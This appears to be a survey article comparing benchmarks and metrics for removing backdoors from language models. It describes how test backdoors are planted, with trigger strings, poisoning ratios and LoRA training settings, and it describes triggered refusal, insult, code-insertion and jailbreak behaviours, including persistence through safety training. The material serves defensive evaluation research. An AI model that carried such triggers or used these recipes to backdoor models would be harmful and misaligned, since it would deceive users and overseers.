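# Benchmarks and metrics for comparing language model backdoor removal methods

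## What backdoor removal is and how a comparison is run

A backdoor in a large language model is a behaviour that an attacker has trained the model to show only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or other pattern the attacker chose. Without the trigger the model answers as usual, so ordinary use gives little sign that anything is wrong. Backdoor removal means breaking the link between trigger and behaviour in a finished model while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. To compare the many proposed methods, researchers plant their own backdoors, apply each method and count how often the backdoor still works.

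One common test backdoor uses the phrase "Current year: 2024" as its trigger. A chat model with this backdoor recommends novels when a user asks for them, but if the user puts the phrase in front of the same request, the model apologises and replies that, as an AI assistant, it cannot follow the instruction. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses this trigger and this kind of reply. The attack goal is the behaviour the attacker wants from the triggered model. Here it is targeted refusal, a denial of service in which the model refuses a request it would otherwise fulfil. In other test backdoors, the triggered model insults the user ("You are stupid!") or inserts a line of the attacker's code into a program. In a jailbreak backdoor, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

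Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, put the aim of removal as two conditions. Let θ stand for the weights of the backdoored model, θ′ for the weights after the defence, x for an ordinary prompt and τ(x) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Let p(· | x) be the probabilities that a model gives to its possible responses to x. The defender wants

p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x) and p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x).

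The first condition is that the repaired model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. The second is that it still answers ordinary prompts as before. A comparison has to measure both, because an unchanged model fully meets the second condition but keeps its backdoor, while severely damaging the model would remove the backdoor but also ruin its ordinary answers.

### Why removal became a research problem

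Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result. Kim and colleagues point out that its users often have no access to the training data. These users cannot search the data for poisoned examples, which pair a trigger with the attacker's response, so they can only repair the weights or control the output. Most older removal methods are for classifiers, where a successful attack produces a wrong label, and they work poorly on models that write free text.

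Backdoor removal became a pressing problem in 2024, when *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a phrase such as "current year: 2024" could trigger a model to write harmful code. The paper also showed that such backdoors could persist through the usual safety training, both supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024), an early paper on removing backdoors from text-generating models, used the *Sleeper Agents* design for its baselines and first tested how well common safety training removes a backdoor.

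### The defences

Some defences change the model's weights, which is removal in the strict sense, while inference-time defences change only how the model generates text. The comparisons include both kinds.

The simplest removal method is fine-tuning on clean data. The defender continues to train the model on ordinary prompts with good answers, hoping that the updates overwrite the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior. A defender who knows the trigger can use a more direct method, overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), which *Simulate and Eliminate* introduced. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts but keeps the normal answers, which trains the model to ignore the trigger.

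Three further methods come from work on making models smaller or controlling their output. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. *BackdoorLLM* prunes half of them with Wanda, which picks weights that are small and have little activity on ordinary text, on the assumption that the backdoor is stored in these dormant weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, in this case four bits each, which may keep the backdoor from activating. Changing the decoding temperature leaves the weights unchanged. Temperature sets how random the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and a different setting may keep the model from giving the attacker's response. *BackdoorLLM* searched temperatures from 0 to 3 and chose 3.0 against refusal backdoors and 0.5 against jailbreak backdoors.

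CleanGen is also an inference-time defence. *CleanGen* (2024) reports that a backdoored model gives high probability to the tokens of the attacker's content. The method therefore flags suspicious tokens during generation and replaces them with tokens from a reference model, a second model that the defender assumes doesn't have the same backdoor.

Two methods, CROW and BEEAR, add an objective to fine-tuning and do not need the trigger. CROW trains the model on clean examples with small disturbances of the input, and penalises differences in direction between the internal activations of neighbouring layers. BEEAR searches for disturbances of the embeddings (the numerical form in which the input enters the model) that bring out unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely despite them.

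*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) introduces BD-VAX, a method modeled on vaccination. The defender trains a different invented backdoor into each of several copies of the suspicious model, and trains matching copies on clean data only. Weight components that shift strongly and in the same direction across the backdoored copies are suspected of carrying the backdoor. The defender resets these components or sets them to zero, then repairs the model by briefly fine-tuning it on about 200 clean examples.

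Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE requires no training, but the defender must know the trigger. The defender records the model's internal activations with and without the trigger and takes the difference between the two averages as a "backdoor direction". They then edit the weights so that the edited layers write nothing along that direction, while protecting four directions associated with refusing harmful requests.

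### The steps of a comparison

A comparison starts from an original model, before anyone trains a backdoor into it. Kim and colleagues used two small, recent models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Li and Kim worked mainly with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, an older family, and Li and colleagues ran their defences only on the 7-billion version. The original model's family and size can change the outcome, as can the strength of its safety training, especially for jailbreak backdoors.

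The experimenters then implant the backdoor. They fine-tune the original model on a mixture of ordinary examples and poisoned ones, and the training minimises a sum of two errors:

L_clean + λ · L_backdoor.

The first term measures how far the model's answers to ordinary prompts are from the correct ones. The second measures how far its answers to triggered prompts are from what the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two. The experimenters choose the trigger, the attack goal and the mix of clean and poisoned examples. For the insult backdoor, Kim and colleagues used the *BackdoorLLM* training set, which has 500 poisoned and 500 clean examples. For targeted refusal, they extended the set to 3,000 examples, of which 500 were poisoned. They trained most of their backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and a few by training the full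 model. A backdoor confined to those added weights may need a different removal method from one spread through every layer.

Before any defence runs, somebody has to confirm that the backdoor works. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour:

ASR = 100 × (triggered responses with the behaviour) / (triggered prompts).

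The false-trigger rate is the same share computed on prompts without the trigger. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the six backdoors on Gemma averaged an ASR of 99.50% and a false-trigger rate of 1.25%, so they fired on nearly all triggered prompts and rarely on others. But one of the insult backdoors that Li and Kim tested their defences on, with the year as its trigger, fired on only 4.30% of triggered prompts in the smaller Llama model, which left the defences very little to remove. Evaluators can therefore choose whether to require a minimum ASR at this step. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) set a minimum of 90% for part of their analysis in *TARE*, an audit of comparisons of defences for image classifiers.

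The experimenters then apply the defence, and every defence has settings. For fine-tuning on clean data, Li and colleagues used 100 examples for three passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, Kim and colleagues used 100 examples for five passes at 0.0002, and Li and Kim used 200 examples. In CROW, a coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. It was 11 in *BackdoorLLM* and 5.5 for the insult and refusal backdoors of Kim and colleagues. A stronger setting may remove more of the backdoor but do more damage to the model's other behaviour. The experimenters also decide what to give each defender. OSFT and NEEDLE receive the trigger, and CleanGen receives a second model.

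The test of the repaired model repeats the earlier measurement on prompts with and without the trigger. Kim and colleagues used 200 prompts of each kind, had the model choose its most probable token at each step, and stopped each response after 256 tokens (512 for code). Both kinds of prompt are necessary because a repaired model may refuse every request. Its ASR on a refusal backdoor would then be high whether or not the trigger had any effect, and only the prompts without the trigger would reveal this. The results can also depend on what counts as a success. For refusals, Kim and colleagues followed *BackdoorLLM* and searched each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry". For code, they required the attacker's exact string.

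Then the experimenters test clean utility, how well the model performs on ordinary prompts. The three comparisons measure different things under this heading:

- Li and colleagues report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text (lower is better).
- Li and Kim use ten benchmarks with fixed answers, among them tests of school science, common sense and arithmetic, and one test of open-ended conversation.
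- Kim and colleagues combine five general benchmarks, and two more for code backdoors, with the rate of harmful responses to 749 harmful prompts. They add the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the backdoored model.

Experimenters choose a baseline as well as a test. They can compare the repaired model with the original model or with the backdoored one, and these two may differ even before the defence is applied. Xu and colleagues argue for a further control, so far on image classifiers. The same defence is applied to a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned data, to measure how much it degrades a model that has no backdoor.

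Each defence now has a set of results for every combination of model, trigger and attack goal, and the experimenters have to aggregate them. Li and colleagues average over five types of attack, separately for refusal and jailbreak backdoors. Kim and colleagues average over six backdoors, built from three attack goals and two triggers, and report the standard deviation alongside the mean. The choice of what to pool matters because very different results can have the same average. A mean ASR of about 17% could come from a defence that removes five backdoors completely and leaves the sixth at 100%, or from one that weakens all six to 17%.

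The last step is to rank the defences. Ranking by ASR alone will favour aggressive defences, so Kim and colleagues mark the best defence on each measure separately, and a method can lead on one measure and trail on another. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for image classifiers, combines the drop in attack success and the loss of accuracy into a single rating. The ranking also depends on which methods are compared. Li and Kim included only competing methods that need neither the trigger nor an outside clean model, which excludes OSFT and CleanGen. Kim and colleagues included OSFT but tested no inference-time defence. Neither comparison includes BEEAR, and it is not among the seven defences in *BackdoorLLM*.

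## How the shared test suites are built

A shared test suite supplies the backdoors, test prompts and scoring rules so that research groups can test their defences against the same attacks. For models that write free text, much of this material comes from *BackdoorLLM*, which Kim and colleagues also drew on. Li and colleagues first posted the suite in August 2024 and revised it in May 2025. In the version published in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, they count eight attacks in four classes, seven attack goals, six model architectures and more than 200 experiments, most of which measure how well the attacks work.

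### Four ways to plant a backdoor

Five of the eight attacks use data poisoning, which means fine-tuning the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. This works for practically any attack goal because the attacker can write any response into the poisoned examples.

Weight poisoning changes the model's parameters directly. The suite has one attack of this kind, BadEdit, which needs very little data. Li and colleagues used 13 to 23 examples per task, with the meaningless string "tq" as the trigger. In one task, the edited model had to label any film review containing "tq" as negative.

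A hidden-state attack alters the model's internal activations. In the suite's example, TA² (Trojan Activation Attack), the attacker compares the activations for a normal answer with those for an answer from a second model that has no safety training. The difference is a steering vector, which the attacker adds to the activations while the model generates text. The attacker also chooses the vector's strength. Li and colleagues tried seven strengths for each model and discarded those that raised the text's perplexity to 200 or more.

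Chain-of-thought attacks corrupt the model's step-by-step reasoning. BadChain does this entirely through the prompt, where the attacker writes several worked examples, some or all of which contain the trigger "@_@" and a false extra step. For arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. The model adds the same false step when a new question ends with the trigger.

Data poisoning and BadEdit change the model's weights, and a defender can try to undo that change. BadChain leaves the weights alone, and TA² intervenes only while the model is generating, so a removal method has nothing to repair in either case. Li and colleagues tested defences only against data poisoning because, they said, no public defences existed for the other classes of attack. This reason is not entirely convincing for BadEdit, since fine-tuning, pruning and CROW do not depend on how the backdoor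 got into the weights and could all be run on an edited model. However, BadEdit worked less well on the larger chat models even before any defence was applied.

### Five attacks from three strings

The five data-poisoning attacks carry the names of earlier papers, but within *BackdoorLLM* they differ only in the trigger and where it goes.

| Attack | Trigger | Position in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
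| BadNets | "BadMagic" | Random |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | At the beginning |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | At the beginning |
| MTBA | One of the three strings, chosen at random for each prompt | Varies |
| CTBA | All three strings in the same prompt | Separate places |

An MTBA model has three triggers, any of which should work alone, while a CTBA model learns from prompts that contain all three at once. Each trigger string appears in three of the five attacks. This makes the attacks less varied than they appear, and a defence that copes well with "BadMagic" may gain an advantage in BadNets, MTBA and CTBA together. An average over the five is still useful, but the attacks are not five independent tests.

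*BackdoorLLM* changes the trigger used in virtual prompt injection (VPI). In the original attack, the backdoor activates when the conversation turns to OpenAI, whatever words the user chooses. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classes VPI as a semantic attack, one that responds to meaning. In *BackdoorLLM*, the trigger is a fixed two-word phrase placed before an unrelated request, such as one to insert commas in a sentence. A model can learn to react to those two words without recognising the topic, so removing this backdoor does not show that a defence can remove one triggered by a topic.

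Anyone rebuilding the attacks should also check the data, because a backdoor trained from the description alone may differ somewhat from the one used in the published results. In some of the sample prompts that Li and colleagues print, the Sleeper trigger is "Current year 2023", and the samples for MTBA and CTBA have "2024" or "OpenAI" alone where the description calls for the full phrase.

Li and colleagues built 80 backdoored models by combining the five attacks with four goals on four chat models. Two of the goals are targeted refusal and jailbreaking. A third, which they call sentiment steering, is the source of the insult backdoor. They define it as shifting the tone of the model's text about a topic, but in the printed samples the model just adds the insult to its answers, including one to a request for web page styling. The fourth goal, sentiment misclassification, makes the model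 mislabel film reviews, and they include it only for comparison with older work. The other three of the suite's seven goals, which are toxic text, biased text and wrong answers to mathematical problems, belong to TA² and BadChain.

### The training recipe

All five attacks use the training objective given earlier, L_clean + λ · L_backdoor, where λ weights the backdoor error. The clean term also helps hide the backdoor, since a model that misbehaved on ordinary prompts would soon raise suspicion.

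In practice the proportions of the training data can do the work of λ. Suppose that a mixture holds N clean and M poisoned examples and that every example counts equally. The average error is then proportional to

L_clean + (M/N) · L_backdoor,

so that λ equals M/N. For the jailbreak backdoors, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 400 harmful requests with the trigger, each followed by a harmful answer, and 400 harmful requests without it, each followed by the refusal that a safe model would give. Both errors count equally, and λ is 1. In Kim and colleagues' refusal set, with 500 poisoned examples among 3,000, λ is only 0.2. Two backdoors with the same trigger and the same goal can thus come from quite different training, and it would be unsurprising if they also differed in how easily a defence removes them.

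The untriggered half of the jailbreak data pairs harmful requests with refusals. Without it, the model could reduce its error by answering every harmful request, which would make it generally unsafe without giving it a backdoor. Only the trigger distinguishes the two halves, so the model has to use the trigger to decide whether to refuse. But the mixture contains no ordinary requests, so the training doesn't correct any change in the model's everyday behaviour that occurs during it.

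The fine-tuning itself is cheap. Li and colleagues used LoRA for five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0002. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, with r much smaller than m or n. The attacker trains r(m + n) numbers, whereas full fine-tuning would train mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, that is about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Training on the 800 jailbreak examples takes about 500 updates in total on a single processor, with two examples per batch and an update after every four batches.

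### The test data

For refusals and insults, Li and colleagues took 500 training and 200 test instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests with answers. For jailbreaking, they report using the first 400 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, for training and 120 for testing.

Li and colleagues elsewhere put the size of AdvBench at 500 requests, 20 fewer than this split needs. The published rates are also impossible with 120 test prompts, where each response would be worth 0.83 percentage points. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the five attacks reached jailbreak ASRs of 81.82, 82.83, 83.84, 84.85 and 87.88%, which match 81, 82, 83, 84 and 87 successes out of 99, so the test set probably held 99 prompts. With so few prompts, an ASR of 85% has a sampling error of about seven points either way, and two defences with jailbreak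 ASRs three or four points apart may not differ at all.

### The defence toolkit and later additions

Six of the toolkit's seven defences are fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, the temperature search, CleanGen and CROW. The seventh, GPT-Judge, is a detector that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide whether an input contains a backdoor trigger, without changing the suspicious model. Li and colleagues report detection results for GPT-Judge, and ASR and perplexity for the other six. Combining five attacks, two goals and these six defences gives 60 repaired or defended models, all versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

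That model was a conventional choice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* calls it a common basis for evaluating backdoors and defences, and uses it for that reason, with CROW and CleanGen as the defences. Using a fixed model prevents differences in architecture and pre-training from distorting a comparison of triggers, but it also means that a growing number of results describe one model from 2023.

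Li and colleagues also released backdoored models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where their page lists 25 models and a dataset of about 4,200 examples. This helps researchers compare defences because two groups can repair the same backdoored model instead of each training their own. Li and colleagues promised to keep adding new attacks and defences, but the models at the top of the list date from February 2025. These are the refusal versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the jailbreak versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

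Most newer work has appeared as separate suites. *BackdoorVLM* (Juncheng Li and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on models that take images as well as text. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on agents, systems in which a language model plans, stores information and uses tools over many steps. Two of the *BackdoorLLM* researchers also worked on *BackdoorAgent*.

*AutoBackdoor* (2025) is more directly relevant to removal. It uses an agent to write natural-sounding triggers instead of fixed strings. Its attack goals include biased recommendations and false statements, which have no set wording. The paper tests five defences, and none fully suppressed the attacks. CleanGen and CROW, which had done best against refusal backdoors in *BackdoorLLM*, performed poorly on these open-ended goals. This is a good reason to treat success against a fixed string and a fixed reply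 as a minimum requirement for a defence.

### ELBA-Bench

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), published at the language processing conference ACL, is a larger suite with 12 attacks, 18 datasets and more than 1,300 experiments. Liu and colleagues count 12 language models, including open ones of 7 to 33 billion parameters and closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. They criticized existing benchmarks for covering too few attacks and for relying on ASR while neglecting clean performance and how easily someone might notice the trigger.

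Seven of the attacks use LoRA or a version of it that stores the original weights at lower precision. The other five require no training and work through the prompt or through documents that the model retrieves. They include BadChain and PoisonedRAG, which plants false text in a database the model retrieves from. As in *BackdoorLLM*, only the trained attacks produce a model with a backdoor to remove.

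The triggers are more varied than in *BackdoorLLM*. BadNets here appends the letters "cf" to a prompt. CBA, a composite attack, splits its trigger between the instruction ("instantly") and the text it applies to ("exactly"). TPLLM places one sentence before the text and another after it. GBTL finds its trigger, the word "Options", by optimisation.

The VPI trigger for code is a doubtful test of backdoor removal. Liu and colleagues first used the phrase "discussing Joe Biden" as the VPI trigger, but it had almost no effect on harmful requests and code. For code, they replaced it with an explicit instruction to insert a certain line. A model without any backdoor might well follow that instruction, so a high ASR here could reflect ordinary instruction-following. In that case, a removal method could hardly lower the ASR without also making the model worse at following instructions.

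For jailbreaks, the training data are an important difference from *BackdoorLLM*. Liu and colleagues used 100 triggered harmful requests with answers, 70 untriggered ones with refusals and 330 everyday requests from Alpaca, which should help the model keep its ordinary behaviour. A fifth of the examples are poisoned, which corresponds to a λ of 0.25. The training data for the code backdoor have the same poisoned share, with 140 of 700 programs poisoned. The learning rate, number of passes and batch settings match those of *BackdoorLLM*, so the two suites are comparable in these respects.

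The metrics go well beyond ASR:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test questions that the model answers correctly.
- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Liu and colleagues describe it as a rate on poisoned prompts, but for several attacks it adds up with the ASR to well over 100%, so it almost certainly comes from requests without the trigger.
- The pass rate is the share of ordinary coding requests for which a GPT model judges the resulting program acceptable.
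- Two measures of stealth record how far the trigger changes the meaning of a text and its perplexity.

*ELBA-Bench* also has a "false trigger rate", but it differs from the false-trigger rate defined earlier. Liu and colleagues insert an invalid trigger instead of leaving the trigger out, for example by putting a trigger into the instruction where it does not belong, and count how often the backdoor still activates. On a task of detecting hate speech in tweets, the CBA backdoor in the 7-billion Llama 2 model had an ASR of 100% and a false trigger rate of 99%. The model had evidently learned a much looser trigger than the attacker intended. *BackdoorLLM* would not reveal this, because it tests only prompts with the complete trigger and prompts with no trigger. This also matters for removal, because a repaired model might ignore the exact trigger and still react to something close to it.

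To rank the attacks on classification tasks, Liu and colleagues combine clean accuracy (CACC) and ASR in a weighted harmonic mean, averaged over models and datasets:

Score = average of 1 / (0.3/CACC + 0.7/ASR).

A low value lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. With a clean accuracy of 95% and an ASR of 50%, the score is 58.3, whereas the ordinary weighted average would be 63.5. An attack therefore cannot make up for a weak backdoor with excellent clean performance. The same approach would suit defences if ASR were replaced with 100 minus ASR, so that a method that leaves the backdoor intact could not rank highly just by preserving clean accuracy.

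But *ELBA-Bench* does not compare defences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge its lack of support for defensive strategies as a limitation. Researchers can use its attacks, data and several metrics, but it has no published removal results to compare against.

### Older suites for classifiers

Shared test suites come from research on classifiers. OpenBackdoor provided common implementations of attacks and defences for text classifiers, and BackdoorBench did the same for image classifiers. Wu, Chen and colleagues explain in *BackdoorBench* (2024) that progress was hard to measure because authors tested new methods against few older ones, on few models and datasets, and under differing assumptions. The first version, from 2022, had 8 attacks and 9 defences. The extended version has 20 attacks and 32 defences, in a common codebase with one protocol for preparing data, attacking, defending and evaluating.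 Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, over four models, four datasets and five proportions of poisoned data. No suite for generative language models comes close to this scale, and *BackdoorLLM* has only 60 results.

The protocol carries over to free text fairly well, but the scoring does not. A classifier's output can be checked directly against the attacker's label, whereas someone has to decide whether free text counts as a refusal or as harmful. The baseline also varies by task. When Li and colleagues tested the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on film reviews, it gave the attacker's label on 53.66% of triggered prompts without any backdoor, because there are only two labels. On targeted refusal the figure was 0.21%. An ASR of 50% after a defence is therefore about the baseline for film reviews, but on targeted refusal it means the backdoor still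 works on about half of triggered prompts. Many image triggers, such as a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, also have no counterpart in text.

The American intelligence research agency IARPA started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors and extended it in 2022 to removing them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The organisers kept the test data secret and published scores on a leaderboard, whereas the triggers, training data and many of the models in *BackdoorLLM* are public. Developers can therefore adjust a defence, even unintentionally, until it does well on exactly those three trigger strings. Secrecy prevents this but makes results harder for outsiders to check. After several years of such tests, Reese and colleagues still regard removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance as an unsolved problem.

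The three suites with published designs compare as follows. The counts are those of their authors.

| Suite | Attacks | Attack goals | Models | Defences tested | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | 8: five by data poisoning, one each by weight editing, activation steering and prompting | Refusal, jailbreaking, insults, toxicity, bias, wrong mathematics, wrong sentiment labels | 6 architectures; defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat only | 7, against data poisoning with refusal and jailbreak goals | ASR with and without the trigger; perplexity for defences |
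| *ELBA-Bench* | 12: seven with fine-tuning, five without | Wrong labels, harmful answers, code insertion, wrong reasoning, wrong answers to factual questions | 12, open and closed | None | ASR, clean accuracy, false trigger rate, refusal rate, pass rate, two measures of stealth |
| *BackdoorBench* | 20 | Wrong labels | 4 image classifiers | 32 | ASR, clean accuracy and a rating that combines changes in both |

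## Measuring whether the backdoor still works

All three suites report attack success rates, but an ASR of 20% in one paper may mean something different from 20% in another, because experimenters differ in what they accept as the attacker's behaviour. Call their success test J, with J = 1 if a response shows the behaviour and J = 0 if it does not. If f(x) is the model's response to a prompt x, and τ(x) again stands for x with the trigger inserted, the two rates over N test prompts are

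ASR = (100/N) · Σᵢ J(f(τ(xᵢ))),

false-trigger rate = (100/N) · Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ)).

Both rates should be measured with the same J. If J wrongly accepts some ordinary answers, it will do so with and without the trigger, so the difference between the rates will still show roughly how much the trigger adds. For example, a defended model with an ASR of 30% and a false-trigger rate of 29% has practically no backdoor left, though it may have other problems.

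The false-trigger rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Li and colleagues report rates of at most 3.5% for refusal backdoors, but they measured them on everyday requests. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on the same data often gave the attacker's refusal to harmful requests that contained no trigger. This would distort later safety measurements, because some refusals of harmful requests would come from the backdoor and disappear when it was removed. Kim and colleagues therefore added harmful requests to the training data, with and without the trigger, and paired each with an ordinary safe refusal.

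### Recognising the attacker's behaviour

The strictest test looks for a fixed string in the output, as Kim and colleagues do for their code backdoor. This works well in their case because the attacker wants the model to write one particular line, which contains a made-up secret key. Exact matching works badly for refusals because a model can word them in many ways. If the attacker trained the model to reply "I am sorry" and a defence leaves it replying "We are sorry", the user still gets no help, but exact matching counts the backdoor as gone.

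Checking for any phrase from a list is a looser test. Kim and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains any of eight phrases, including "sorry", "as an AI", "I do not" and "will not", so an answer about a plant that will not survive frost would count. Their list for insults includes "Negative" and "I do not feel comfortable", so an explanation of negative numbers would count as an insult. Such false positives seem rare on everyday requests. After each of the four fine-tuning defences they tested, the models matched the lists on fewer than 1% of untriggered prompts on average.

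For jailbreak backdoors, experimenters often count a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains no refusal phrase. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), a paper on backdoor removal, uses a list of 18 phrases, such as "I apologize", "I cannot" and "As a language model". This method counts a refusal worded differently ("That would be illegal, and I won't help") as a successful jailbreak, and it counts a harmful story as a refusal if a character says "I do not care", which contains a listed phrase.

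The reversal also changes how damage to the model affects ASR. If a defence leaves the model producing only gibberish, the output no longer matches any refusal phrase. ASR then falls towards 0% on a refusal backdoor, as if the defence had worked perfectly, but rises towards 100% on a jailbreak backdoor. This kind of error could occur in *BackdoorLLM*, which includes a temperature of 3.0 among the settings it uses as a defence against refusal backdoors.

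A low attack success rate (ASR) on a jailbreak backdoor can be misleading, because a model that refuses every request also achieves one. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR against a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The ASR fell from 83.84% to 8.08%, but the model's helpfulness score on ordinary requests also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 on a ten-point scale. These results would fit a model that refuses nearly every request.

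Matching against a phrase list also doesn't show whether a compliant answer is harmful. Li and colleagues print a guide to cheating in college exams as an example of a successful jailbreak, but its first step, "Understand the material", is study advice. Counting such answers as harmful inflates the ASR of the backdoored model and can make a defence look weaker than it is.

Trained classifiers avoid some of these problems because they classify the whole response. Li and colleagues used one, HateBERT, to recognise toxic text. Another, WildGuard, labels refusals and harmful content separately, so a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. Kim and colleagues used WildGuard to measure safety but still measured the ASR by matching keywords and exact strings.

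The most flexible test is to have another language model judge the response against a written definition of the behaviour. This is almost the only option when the attack's goal has no set wording. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses a language model to score how strongly each response expresses the attacker's opinion. According to the paper, a more advanced judge would probably give different scores but preserve the relative trends. Even if this holds, scores from papers that used different judges are not comparable.

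### How far the tests disagree

The most direct evidence about defended models comes from *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The post trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained the phrase "Current Year: 2024". It then reproduced two published removal techniques and scored the same outputs twice, once by exact match and once with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The judge classified each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused.

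One technique switches off the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that contribute most to the attacker's reply. With 32 heads off, the Llama model still refused about 99% of the triggered requests, according to the judge. Its exact-match ASR nevertheless fell from 99.61% to 65.23%, partly because the model had changed the wording of the refusal to a variant of "We are sorry" in 58 of the 256 outputs.

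The other technique subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the activations of one layer. By exact match it removed 95% of the backdoor from Llama and 75% from Qwen. The post's stricter figures are 46% and 28%, but these measure more than missed refusals. They come from a behavioural attack success rate:

BASR = 1 − (good answers after removal) / (good answers expected without the trigger).

For Llama, good answers rose to 30.47% of all triggered responses, against an expected 65.63%. The BASR is therefore 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%, down about 46 percentage points from 100% before the defence. A wrong answer to a triggered prompt counts against the defence as much as a refusal does. This is a sensible definition of recovery, but it doesn't separate the backdoor's remaining effect from damage done by the defence.

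The choice of test also changed which version of the technique looked best. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama scored best on exact matching, but 69.5% of the resulting answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. By the same calculation, the layer 20 version restored only about 5% of the expected good answers.

Exact matching can also miss a backdoor entirely. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied whether a backdoor passes from a teacher model to a student trained on the teacher's outputs. Exact matching gave an ASR of 0.0% for every student, but a language model judge found refusals on up to 85.5% of triggered prompts. On the teachers, which used the attacker's exact refusal sentence, the two tests agreed to within one percentage point. The students had evidently learned to refuse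 without learning the sentence. Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data could similarly remove the sentence but leave the refusals, although this study did not test that.

Phrase lists work better than exact strings, but they also become less reliable once someone has edited the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared refusal keywords with WildGuard on models whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing. Over the first 100 tokens of each response, the two tests gave nearly the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models. On individual models, they differed by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Keywords gave the higher rate for some models and WildGuard for others, so no fixed correction would help. Over the full responses, keywords counted 8.4 points more refusals, mainly because of phrases that appeared later in the text. Experimenters who compare keyword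 ASRs therefore need to cut off all responses at the same length.

The study also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa between keyword matching and WildGuard fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.40 for the edited ones, while kappa between two language model judges was 0.82. Part of the fall may reflect how rare refusals had become, since kappa tends to drop when nearly all responses have the same label. Still, backdoor removal also edits a model's weights, so a phrase list validated on the backdoored model may not work on the repaired one.

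Language model judges need checking as well. The judge in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 responses. In the LessWrong post, the judge and the author disagreed on 24 of 280 responses. After reading the judge's reasoning, the author attributed 13 of these disagreements to the judge's errors and 11 to their own, which gives the judge an accuracy of 95.4%. A second person who had not seen the judge's reasoning would have been a stronger check.

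Even a small error rate limits what a judge can establish near 0% or 100%. Let p be the true ASR as a fraction, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and c the share of failures that it correctly rejects. The judge will on average report

m = s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p).

If a judge correctly labels 95% of successful attacks (s = 0.95) and 95% of failed ones (c = 0.95), the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 5% for a completely removed backdoor and 95% for a fully working one. Experimenters who have measured s and c on hand-labelled responses can calculate the true rate, p = (m + c − 1)/(s + c − 1), where m is the measured ASR. The hand-labelled responses have to come from the defended model, since its answers may be harder to judge than the original model's.

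### The test behind BackdoorLLM's jailbreak figures

*BackdoorLLM*, by Li and colleagues, defines the jailbreak goal as producing harmful responses but does not state how it identifies them. Iwahana and colleagues report that the suite searches for refusal keywords and evaluates jailbreaking on 99 examples, and they did the same. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which runs its backdoor experiments on the suite, also counts any non-refusal to a harmful request as a success. The published jailbreak ASRs therefore almost certainly measure how often the model did not refuse, rather than how often it gave usable harmful instructions.

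Accounts of how *BackdoorLLM* measures targeted refusal conflict. Kim and colleagues write that their phrase lists exactly follow the suite, while *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* describes its metric as an exact match to the whole refusal sentence. The first account is more believable because it gives the individual phrases, and "Negative" on the insult list looks like a leftover from the suite's film review task. The difference matters when comparing refusal results across papers, because a defence that only changes the wording of the refusal would score close to 0% with exact matching and close to 100% with the phrase list.

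### Why full removal need not mean 0%

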